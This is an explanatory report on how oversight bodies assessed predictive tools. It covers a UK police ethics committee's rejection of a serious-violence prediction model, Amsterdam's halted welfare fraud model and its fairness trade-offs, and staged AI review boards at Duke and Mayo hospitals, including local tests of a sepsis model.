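Option E works as a delay, and the committee usually named the information it wanted. Option C is harder to interpret. The county lines project had not started, so its developers could still add the protections for exploited children that the committee asked for. If a project were almost ready, a force in a hurry might act on the word "approve" and put off the amendments.

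### What the model was meant to predict

The model came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a programme that West Midlands Police led on behalf of several forces, with funding from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) contains the developers' proposal to predict which people already known to the police would be charged with their first serious gun or knife offence within the next 24 months.

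The model used more than 20 indicators built from crime records, intelligence reports, custody records, data on organised crime groups and the Police National Computer. The indicators included a person's age, the number and severity of past offences, links to other people in police records, how often intelligence reports mentioned knives, and the time since the person was first reported as a victim of crime. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, turned the indicators into a risk score.

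The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location to reduce bias, but the remaining data can still be biased. If officers stop people from one neighbourhood more often, those people will have more records and more recorded links to each other, and the model can give them higher scores even without location data. The developers acknowledged that biased source data would bias the results, and said they were monitoring for this.

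Officers would have seen the scores as extra information. The developers promised that a score would never be the only reason for an intervention and would not be used in charge or bail decisions. They concluded that wrong predictions would mainly waste resources, with "minimal impact on individual rights". This was surprising, because they had not yet settled what the police would do with the people the model flagged.

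### The accuracy first reported

In November 2019 the developers showed the committee how the model had performed on past data. The slides, published as the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *NDAS An overview* (2019), give results for several cut-offs, the scores above which the model classifies someone as high risk. The results are for the West Midlands and predate the first report of the coding error.

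| Cut-off | People flagged | Later charged with serious violence | Share of flagged people correctly identified | Share of all offenders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,016 | 371 | 18.4% | 30.8% |
| 70% | 705 | 240 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
| 80% | 200 | 101 | 50.5% | 8.4% |
| 82% | 136 | 74 | 54.4% | 6.1% |

The model's precision, the share of flagged people it identified correctly, was 54% at the strictest cut-off in the West Midlands and 74% in West Yorkshire (99 of 134 people). The overview slide gave only "73% precision rate", close to the better of the two. At the strictest cut-off in the West Midlands, the model still missed about 94% of the people who went on to commit serious violence. With a lower cut-off, it found more of them but wrongly flagged far more people.

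Of the 62 people the model wrongly flagged in the West Midlands, the developers listed eight as suspects in serious violence and 53 as involved in other crimes. "Involved" did not always mean that the person had done something wrong, so the model's mistakes may not have been mostly about people the police had reason to watch anyway. In West Yorkshire, the developers put 28 people in this category and listed only 14 of them as offenders.

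### The coding error and the rejection

By spring 2020, the developers had told the committee about coding errors that made the model unviable, so the 54% and 74% figures are no longer reliable. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020) sets members' comments beside the developers' replies, but doesn't describe the errors. One member warned that, in the worst case, such a model could lead to coercive action against people without a reasonable basis for predicting that they would commit a crime. The same member praised the team for finding the flaws in its own work.

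At that point, the committee asked for more information instead of rejecting the project. It told the developers to consider whether violence prediction had an underlying problem, such as police data leaving out much of what matters. The developers agreed that AI had limits in predicting violence and said they would turn the model into an aid for decisions officers were already making.

They returned in July with a model that their representative, Superintendent Nick Dale, called radically different. It picked out the 100 people it rated most likely to commit serious violence, and officers would have to justify any action with more than the score. It could also help a force prioritise among people the force had already identified. Dale said early results for this second use were more precise than the force's own decisions. The minutes don't give a corrected percentage for either use, and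 one member said the accuracy of individual predictions was "clearly very low".

The committee voted unanimously for option D. It said the developers had not shown how the model would improve current decisions or why its accuracy was good enough. They had also not provided detailed safeguards for young people against unfair targeting and harmful, coercive interventions. The committee had raised these concerns more than once without a clear enough answer, so it advised the force to discontinue the project as it stood.

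### Why low precision matters when the event is rare

In the spring, the committee had also asked for results in a plainer form that showed how many people in a group the model would correctly identify, falsely identify and miss. An invented example shows why this is useful.

Suppose the police hold records on 100,000 people, and 100 of them will commit serious violence in the next two years. That is close to the rate among the 1.1 million people left in the West Midlands data after the developers removed those with low crime severity scores. Suppose also that a model correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

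That 1% is 999 people, so the model flags 1,079 people in all, and only 80 of them, or 7.4%, would commit the offence. It misses the other 20 offenders. The model is about 99% accurate overall, but a model that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate. For at least half the people it flags to be offenders, while still finding 80 of them, the model could wrongly flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 people who would not commit the offence.

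The prediction is still informative, because a flagged person is 74 times as likely as the average person in the group to commit serious violence. That might be enough to justify offering them a mentor or help finding work, as long as they could refuse and the offer did not mark them as a suspect. It is a very poor reason to stop and search them or visit their home, because the police would be wrong 12 times for every time they were right.

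Police attention can also make the prediction seem more accurate than it is. If officers watch a flagged teenager more closely, they will probably notice more minor offences and write more reports about him, which could then raise his score. A committee member raised a similar worry about self-fulfilling predictions when the committee discussed the knife crime forecast.

### Which objections a better model would answer

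The committee had two grounds for refusing the model. The first was that the developers had not shown that it worked. A better model could remove this objection, but its developers would have to compare its predictions with the decisions officers already make. If only 5% of the people on a force's own list went on to commit serious violence, a model that was right about 10% of the people it flagged would be an improvement, even though it would be wrong about the other 90%.

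The second ground is what the police might do with the predictions, which would remain a concern even if the model were more accurate. If the model were right about 70% of the people it flagged, officers would probably trust it more and act on it more firmly, so they might treat the other 30% worse than if they distrusted the model. Coercing the 70% would also mean restricting people for a serious offence they had not yet committed.

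The committee asked for safeguards and didn't say that predicting violence by individuals is always wrong, so a model that only led to voluntary support might have satisfied it. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits goes further, because it applies however accurate the model is.

The committee's advice on a modern slavery tool suggests that a tool's purpose mattered a lot. This tool was also imperfect, but it was meant to find victims as well as suspects, and the committee supported it with minor amendments. Some members were still uneasy, partly because the developers would not guarantee that information about victims would be kept from immigration enforcement.

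I think the second ground was the stronger reason for rejecting the violence model. Developers can often improve a model's precision, and a committee that objects only to low precision will find it hard to refuse a more precise version. If the committee objects to the consequences, the force has to say what will happen to the people who are flagged.

### The limits of advice

The chief constable and the commissioner must consider the committee's advice, but they can reject it. If they reject it, they must tell the committee and normally give reasons, unless the reasons need to stay secret. The chief constable can also withhold a very sensitive project from the committee in exceptional circumstances. The two officials decide which papers to publish.

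The outcome was close to what the committee wanted. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *National Data Analytics Solution* (2022), a paper for the committee's November 2021 meeting, the developers described the model as paused, though the committee had advised ending it. By then the developers had brought the committee a separate violent crime tool that did not use predictive modelling. The committee's advice may not have been the main cause of the pause, since the coding error had already seriously damaged the project.

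The published minutes probably made the committee's advice harder to ignore, because a chief constable who used the model anyway would have had to defend that decision after a unanimous public rejection.

In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones for use in schools despite the vote. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations drew attention to the decision but also meant that the members most willing to object would not review the company's next product.

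The West Midlands committee also had little time for each project. On 1 July 2020 it had eight to consider in two and a half hours, including a ten-minute break, which left less than 18 minutes each. It asked the developers to concentrate on fewer projects. It also wanted them to explain their methods in terms a lay member could understand, and always to state what the police would do with the results.

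Like company directors, the committee's members depend on what developers tell them. They saw the original accuracy figures, but they couldn't have found the coding error from slides. Some of the developers' replies were confusing. They said the modern slavery tool had a recall of 60.6%, meaning it found that share of true cases, but missed only 17.02% of cases. By the formula they gave, it would miss 39.4%, so the 17.02% must measure something else. The committee's published advice didn't mention the discrepancy.

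The force's executive team has normally approved a project from its Data Analytics Lab before the committee considers it, so stopping the project means reversing a decision. One member complained that the violence model was being "pushed forward no matter what", and several others agreed. Projects are much easier to stop early. At the same July meeting, the Lab reported that it had tried to predict violence from reports of community tension, found no useful link and dropped the idea. The committee praised the Lab for this.

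### The committee's influence and present state

*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* studied the committee's influence through 26 interviews and other methods. According to the committee's successor, the study praised the committee for focusing on live and upcoming projects rather than theoretical ideas, and described it as a national model for the ethical use of AI in policing. The research was close to the committee, whose chair told members in March 2024 that some of them would be interviewed, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). People who know the committee well can explain how it works, but they may also have reasons to see it as important.

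At the same meeting, the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend in future. The terms of reference had included a seat for one since at least 2019. Without one, members would find it harder to learn how officers use a tool or to get a commitment to change it.

The committee is now called the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel, and it is still advisory. Its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives examples of the panel's influence, including changes to an AI chatbot that the force introduced to handle non-emergency calls. After members raised concerns, the force began telling callers that they were not talking to a person and let them bypass the chatbot to reach one. These changes are useful, but the panel is describing its own success.

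In December 2025, West Midlands Police disclosed that it was using four machine learning models. The panel has also considered another model that makes predictions about individuals, estimating the probability that someone with a history of stalking or harassment, as a victim or a perpetrator, will suffer or commit a serious crime. Members were concerned about false positives and false negatives, and about whether the model amounted to predictive policing, and they asked the developers to return after more work. The annual report doesn't state what error rate or safeguards would satisfy the panel.

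## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: stopped after a live pilot

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, Amsterdam's alderman for social affairs, ended a pilot of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. As a member of the city's executive, he could stop the project himself, whereas the West Midlands committee could only advise. The city had spent years trying to make the model fair, but in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 live applications, the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

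The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main article from an investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on the records and sent back the totals. The journalists had to trust the city to run those tests honestly. They saw no sign that it had altered the numbers, though it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

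### How Smart Check selected applications

The Netherlands had good reason to be wary of such models. Over six years, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Amsterdam said it had the gentler aim of keeping people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

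A caseworker normally reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The city intended Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

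The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a method that shows how much each piece of information adds to the risk score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went through further checks.

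According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flag was justified, a second investigated and a third person made the final decision, so a flag alone did not mean a rejection.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Like the West Midlands police records, these cases could pass old biases on to the model, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The cases were also unusual because staff had labelled more than half of them worth investigating, while ordinary screening flagged only about 7% of people.

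### What counted as a wrong flag

A flag was wrong if the model marked an application as worth investigating and the city's staff then decided it wasn't. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares these errors between groups in four ways for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
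| Share of the group flagged (statistical parity compares this) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of those flagged, share flagged wrongly (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Of the whole group, share flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the false discovery rate shows the opposite, because flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants.

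The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

These measures conflict because the two groups had different shares of cases worth investigating. The table's figures imply that staff had judged 47% of Dutch cases and 60% of non-Dutch cases worth investigating. Out of 1,000 people in each group, that leaves 530 Dutch and 403 non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. If the developers met the city's standard exactly, with 137 wrong flags in each group, a Dutch applicant with a sound application would have a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 34% for a non-Dutch applicant.

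The gap in the false discovery rate would also widen. If the model still correctly flagged 354 non-Dutch applicants, 28% of the flags in that group would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. As long as the groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, no model that makes mistakes can be equal on all four measures. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, which is as much a political choice as a technical one.

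The city's choice was defensible, but an honest applicant would probably care more about the false positive rate. The real difference between the groups may also be smaller than the gap between 47% and 60%. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the "correct" flags were wrong too, and none of the four measures would show it.

### Reweighting the first version

Before the live trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

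The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to cases that deserved investigation if the person had a Western nationality, and to cases that did not deserve it if the person had a non-Western nationality. All other cases got less weight. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and faulty applications.

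The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the measure the city had chosen. The developers did not try to correct any other bias. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew substantially. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city told the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

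### Who advised the city

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represented welfare clients, did not. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. City staff first presented the plan to it in late 2021.

In March 2022 the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

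The last argument is only partly convincing, because caseworkers also read every application to find the same small number. The council would reply that the city shouldn't add a new form of profiling to find so few. The developers treated the council's fundamental objection as a list of possible improvements. They dropped age and several other variables but continued the project, and the council stopped engaging with it.

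Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who reviewed the city's AI systems, warned that reweighting could make the model fairer to migrants overall but still leave it unfair to migrant women, for example. Correcting that could still leave a bias against migrant women in certain postcodes. The bias becomes harder to detect as the groups get smaller.

The elected city council had no vote on the pilot. Its members learned of it in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. By then, the city had been working on the model for years.

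### What the live pilot showed

Before the pilot, the city decided to judge the model mainly on whether it was free of bias and whether it was better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam also lists greater transparency as a goal. Neither account gives the size of the gap between groups that would count as failure.

The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The earlier bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

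The extra investigations probably happened because the model had learned from cases in which about half the people needed investigating. If the true share among new applicants was 7% and nothing else had changed, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that the application needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The bias may have reversed because the weights corrected for patterns in the old investigations that did not exist among new applicants.

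The bias result is uncertain because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 5% of all applicants, or 80 people, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about four times in ten. At that error rate, the city would have needed roughly 15,000 applications to detect such a gap reliably, which would have taken more than two years at the pilot's pace.

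This may be why the city's final evaluation, as summarised on openresearch.amsterdam, called the bias analysis inconclusive. The summary also says the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists' account. That account deserves more weight because the journalists published their data and method, while the summary gives no figures.

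The pilot's design also had a flaw. The model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody knows which of the same applicants they would have flagged. Staff did review the applicants the model flagged, but they already knew it had marked them as suspicious. If caseworkers had screened every application as usual, without seeing the model's scores, the city could have compared the two methods directly.

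### Why the alderman stopped instead of retraining

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, but did not think this was a reason to abandon it. In early November, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

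Groot Wassink announced his decision later that month. He had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and it could not. He later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with an enormous bias, and that some parties "would have rightly criticized" him. After a technical briefing on the evaluation, the council agreed on 17 April 2024 not to extend the pilot or develop the model further. The city planned no further tests, so this was a veto rather than a delay.

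No model could have met his condition, because a trial can show that a bias is probably small but not that it is zero. The caseworkers would have failed the same test. A better condition would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups and required the model to do no worse than caseworkers. Even then, the extra year might not have produced enough applications to show whether the model met it.

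The stronger reason to stop was that the pilot had shown no clear benefit. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered this in under three months, but only if the model selected better than caseworkers. Without that improvement, the city would have exposed applicants to a new risk with no benefit in return.

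The city could still have chosen a narrower option, such as raising the cut-off and scoring new applications for a year without acting on the scores. Applicants would have faced no extra investigations, and the developers would have learned whether either fault could be fixed. But the city would have spent more money on a project that welfare clients had opposed from the start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired more people to contact residents in person.

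### The biased process that remained

When the city ended the pilot, caseworkers took over the first screening again. The city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why AI systems should be held to a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

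They argue that the city gave up a tool it could correct. Developers can test a model on thousands of applications, change it and test it again, while retraining dozens of caseworkers is slower and its effects are harder to measure. The pilot somewhat weakens this argument, because the one correction the city tried made things worse for parents and did not work reliably on new applicants. A model also applies the same bias to everyone it scores, whereas mistakes may vary between caseworkers.

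De Zwart thinks no correction would have been enough, because he doubts that a city may use past data to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that Dutch policy still does too little to protect people from discriminatory risk profiles. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process also discriminated, and said her group had always pointed this out. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork instead.

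This view is more persuasive about the city's priorities than about prediction itself. As long as the city investigates only some applicants, someone has to choose which ones, and a caseworker's suspicion is also a prediction based on past experience. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its predictions might be just as unreliable, but a person selected by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of having their bank records searched.

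The city has been slower to examine its caseworkers than the model, and has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. In a 2024 draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not entirely prevent bias because everyone has it. He said that a second person checks every decision on an application, and that the city would try using random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion.

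Random checks are a good way to measure the problem. By examining a random sample of applicants, investigators can see how many in each group have something wrong with their applications, including those whom caseworkers would have passed. The city could then tell whether caseworkers suspect one group too often. It would also have less biased data than the 3,400 old investigations if it ever reconsidered a model, though Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

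Welfare clients also lost the Participation Council, which had been the first to object. The executive proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, weeks after the pilot ended, and the city council did so in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The timing alone doesn't show that the two decisions were connected. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) provide for a successor made up of clients and their representatives. It can advise the executive without being asked but, like the old council, cannot stop a project.

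## Hospital review boards: approval in stages

Amsterdam went from testing its model on old applications to a live pilot in which a flag could lead to an investigation. Hospitals can add a stage between these two, called silent testing, in which a system runs on live patient data but nobody acts on its output. A committee at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, reviews systems at several points, so it can allow the next step without approving general use.

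### Duke's committee and its four stages

The committee is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Its co-chairs are Michael Pencina, vice dean for data science at Duke's medical school, and Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer. The chairs of its specialist subcommittees are also members, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*.

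Staff must register any electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers machine learning as well as simple formulas that clinicians wrote from experience. This broad scope is sensible because a badly chosen formula can also harm patients, and because nobody can avoid review by arguing that a tool isn't AI.

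A system then passes through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the team shows before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Development | The team builds a model or chooses a product | Results on past patient records |
| Silent testing | The system runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output | Results on new patients, a risk analysis, and plans for training and monitoring |
| Limited clinical use | Some clinicians use the system | Evidence that it makes a difference |
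| General use | The system becomes part of normal care | Regular reports on performance, clinical effect and use |

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft for the committee's faster review route, lists the evidence a team might provide before clinical use. The team weighs the system's benefits against its risks, including the likely effects of false alarms, missed cases and invented output. It checks the system's results for a small, representative group of patients, for example by reading their charts. It also reports on missing data and shows the committee what users will see on the screen.

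Under the draft, the committee also asks for criteria for updating or retiring the system. Getting these before launch helps because the team has more reason to defend the tool once colleagues rely on it. The committee also asks for results from a local test environment, even if the product has clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, so the committee has to judge each case.

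### From a safety pilot to 5,000 clinicians

Duke's adoption of an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes shows how the stages can work. In Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Health’s Eric Poon, M.D., on Roll-Out of AI-Based Documentation Tool* (2025), Poon says that Duke first ran a small safety pilot, then tried two competing products with 160 clinicians. The trials began in October 2024. By mid-January Duke had chosen Abridge's product and was offering it to 5,000 clinicians at more than 150 clinics.

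The larger trial gave Duke a good idea of whether clinicians liked the tool but was less suited to finding rare errors. If each of the 160 clinicians had produced 200 notes, and one note in 10,000 contained a dangerous mistake, the trial would have produced about three such notes, which reviewers could easily have missed. At the same rates, 5,000 clinicians would produce 100. A successful trial therefore can't replace monitoring after the wider release.

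Poon describes the committee's approach as "just-in-time". Teams can try a tool before proving that it works, but they must show that it is having an effect before the committee gives them "the green light to continue". This suits a note-taking tool, because a doctor can correct the draft. It would be riskier for a tool that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients, because staff may not notice when it wrongly puts a patient at the back of the queue.

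It isn't clear whether the committee could veto a tool. Poon also said that the positive feedback had made it easier for Duke's leadership to decide to deploy the note-taking tool, which suggests that executives had a say too. In some health systems, executives or the managers who buy a tool make the final decision, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024).

The committee had 52 models in its portfolio in 2022 and had been adding models since January 2021, according to Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*. By April 2025, Duke was investing in roughly 80 AI products, Wicklund (2025) reports in *How to Balance AI Adoption with Governance*. Neither figure shows how many systems the committee approved, held back or retired, so we can't calculate how often it refuses. Poon told Wicklund that Duke needs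 to "fail often and fail fast", but we would need the number of tools it has withdrawn to judge whether it does.

### What silent testing can show

A model can do well on past records but badly on live ones. For example, it may have learned to rely on a diagnosis code that staff enter only after the patient goes home. Old records contain the code, but it is missing when a doctor needs the prediction. Silent testing can reveal this kind of fault before it affects anyone's care.

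Researchers at Stanford silently ran 12 models that predicted laboratory test results. A clinician's click in the medical record triggered each prediction. *DEPLOYR*, which describes the software they used, concludes that silent deployment is needed because performance on new patients varies.

Normal care continues during a silent test, so the hospital can also compare the model's predictions with what clinicians decided without them. This comparison wasn't possible in Amsterdam's live pilot. The hospital can also count the alerts staff would have received. A model that finds most cases may still be useless if a nurse would get 30 alerts a shift. UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, considers the alarm rate and the number of patients staff would have to examine for each case found, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

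Silent testing can't show how clinicians will respond to the output. They may ignore correct alerts because they have seen too many false ones, or accept a wrong suggestion because it looks authoritative. A hospital can learn this only by letting some clinicians use the system, so Duke has a stage of limited clinical use.

### How a local test overturned a vendor's claims

Epic, whose medical record software many American hospitals use, also supplies a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Duke was setting up its committee, *Duke works to create AI algorithmic oversight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, noted that University of Michigan researchers had found that a sepsis model performed worse than expected.

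Andrew Wong and colleagues published the Michigan test of Epic's model in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but detected only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About seven in eight patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. Clinicians gave antibiotics promptly in all but 183 of the 843 cases it detected, so the alerts often added little.

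The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

Even an honestly reported performance figure from a vendor may not apply to a particular hospital. The hospital's patients may be older or sicker, its staff may record symptoms differently, or the vendor may use another definition of sepsis. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter of an online book, warns that a model tested only at academic hospitals in the American northeast may not work well at a hospital that serves mostly poorer patients. The chapter advises hospitals to test on their own data even when the vendor's data came from similar places.

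Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures are therefore poor evidence about the current product.

A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan raised another doubt about the original version. They measured its accuracy at 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. A model whose predictions depend on doctors' own orders can score well without giving them new information.

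Training the model on each hospital's records should help, but it also means no single accuracy figure applies everywhere, so a hospital that buys the redesigned model has even more reason to test it locally.

### What narrowing means in a hospital

A hospital board can restrict a system to one ward, one group of patients or a fixed trial period, or let it advise staff but not act automatically. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposed framework for heart disease tools, recommends that the board approve the intended use, the eligible patients and any prohibited uses before deployment. Changes such as new equipment or a different mix of patients should then trigger another assessment.

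Limiting a system to one high-risk ward can reduce the burden of false alarms, but it doesn't make the model any better at finding sick patients. Suppose a hospital used the original sepsis model only on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate were the same as in the Michigan results. Out of 1,000 patients, the model would correctly flag 66 and wrongly flag about 137, so about one flag in three would be right, instead of one in eight. It would still miss 134 of the 200 patients with sepsis.

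Limiting a system to certain patients makes sense when the evidence covers only them. A board might approve a model for adults only until the developers have tested it on enough children. Duke first used its note-taking tool in ordinary clinics, and in January 2025 it had not yet tried the tool in the emergency department. It was also still deciding when to introduce the tool to doctors in training, who need to learn to write notes themselves.

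A tool that only advises is safer if the clinician has the time and information to disagree. For example, a model could suggest antibiotics but leave the order to a doctor. But Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that human review is "not foolproof" because people tend to rely too heavily on automated advice. In an emergency, a doctor with 30 seconds to decide may treat a suggestion as an instruction.

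A fixed trial period works best if permission ends automatically unless the team presents evidence for continuing. Otherwise, to end the trial, the board has to take away a tool that staff have come to rely on.

### Mayo Clinic's board

Mayo Clinic, another large American health system, set up its Software as a Medical Device Review Board in 2022 to review digital health tools that its own staff develop. The board also considers tools that turn out not to be medical devices. Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*. Most voting members are practising physicians, from fields such as radiology, cardiology and neurology. Other members bring legal, business, research and engineering expertise.

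The board classifies a tool's regulatory risk, recommends whether it needs to go to the FDA, and advises on the controls its developers should adopt. The paper doesn't describe a power to block a tool, but the board's reports inform other committees and executives, so its advice may influence their decision to refuse one.

Much of the board's work is deciding whether a tool counts as a medical device. Under the FDA guidance it was using, software counted as a device if it analysed a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, but not if it used a single blood glucose result and an existing diagnosis to suggest next steps to a clinician. The board also considers whether clinicians can check the reasons for a recommendation and whether they would have time to consider alternatives.

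Most tools built at Mayo are either exempt or not medical devices, so they go through a shorter review. The team usually spends a few hours gathering evidence, and regulatory experts spend about 30 minutes on it. These tools must still meet Mayo's general standards for software and AI. A full review often takes around two weeks and includes at least one board meeting. The shorter review is a good use of limited time, provided that the experts rarely choose it for a risky tool.

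The board's reported caseload is uncertain. Loufek and colleagues give figures of more than 300 requests, more than 150 reviews and about 15% full reviews, but each has a question mark beside it in the text. If they are roughly right, the full board had considered about 22 to 45 tools, depending on whether the percentage refers to reviews or requests. The paper also says that Mayo has applied the evaluation process to thousands of digital tools, but doesn't explain why this number is so much higher.

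The board had no direct link to patients when the paper appeared, partly because the products were proprietary. The authors also wanted to add nurses and other staff. Nurses would be especially useful because they often have to respond to a tool's alerts and would know what other work they'd have to stop to do so.

Duke's process seems better suited to deciding whether to keep using a tool, because teams have to return with evidence from practice. Mayo's board gives developers more detailed help with regulation. A hospital that copied only Mayo's board would still need another body to decide whether a tool works well enough for its patients.

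### Monitoring and withdrawal

Patients and their families often notice ordinary medical errors, but they may not know that an AI tool influenced their care. Joyce and colleagues argue that hospitals therefore need to look for errors involving AI themselves. Duke has added an AI flag to its system for reporting safety incidents. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the investigation. Duke also records near misses, which are more common than injuries and can reveal a fault before it hurts someone.

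The flag works only if the person filing the report suspects that AI was involved. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, the screen may show nothing to make anyone suspicious. A hospital can find these cases by regularly checking whether the model predicted sepsis in the patients who developed it.

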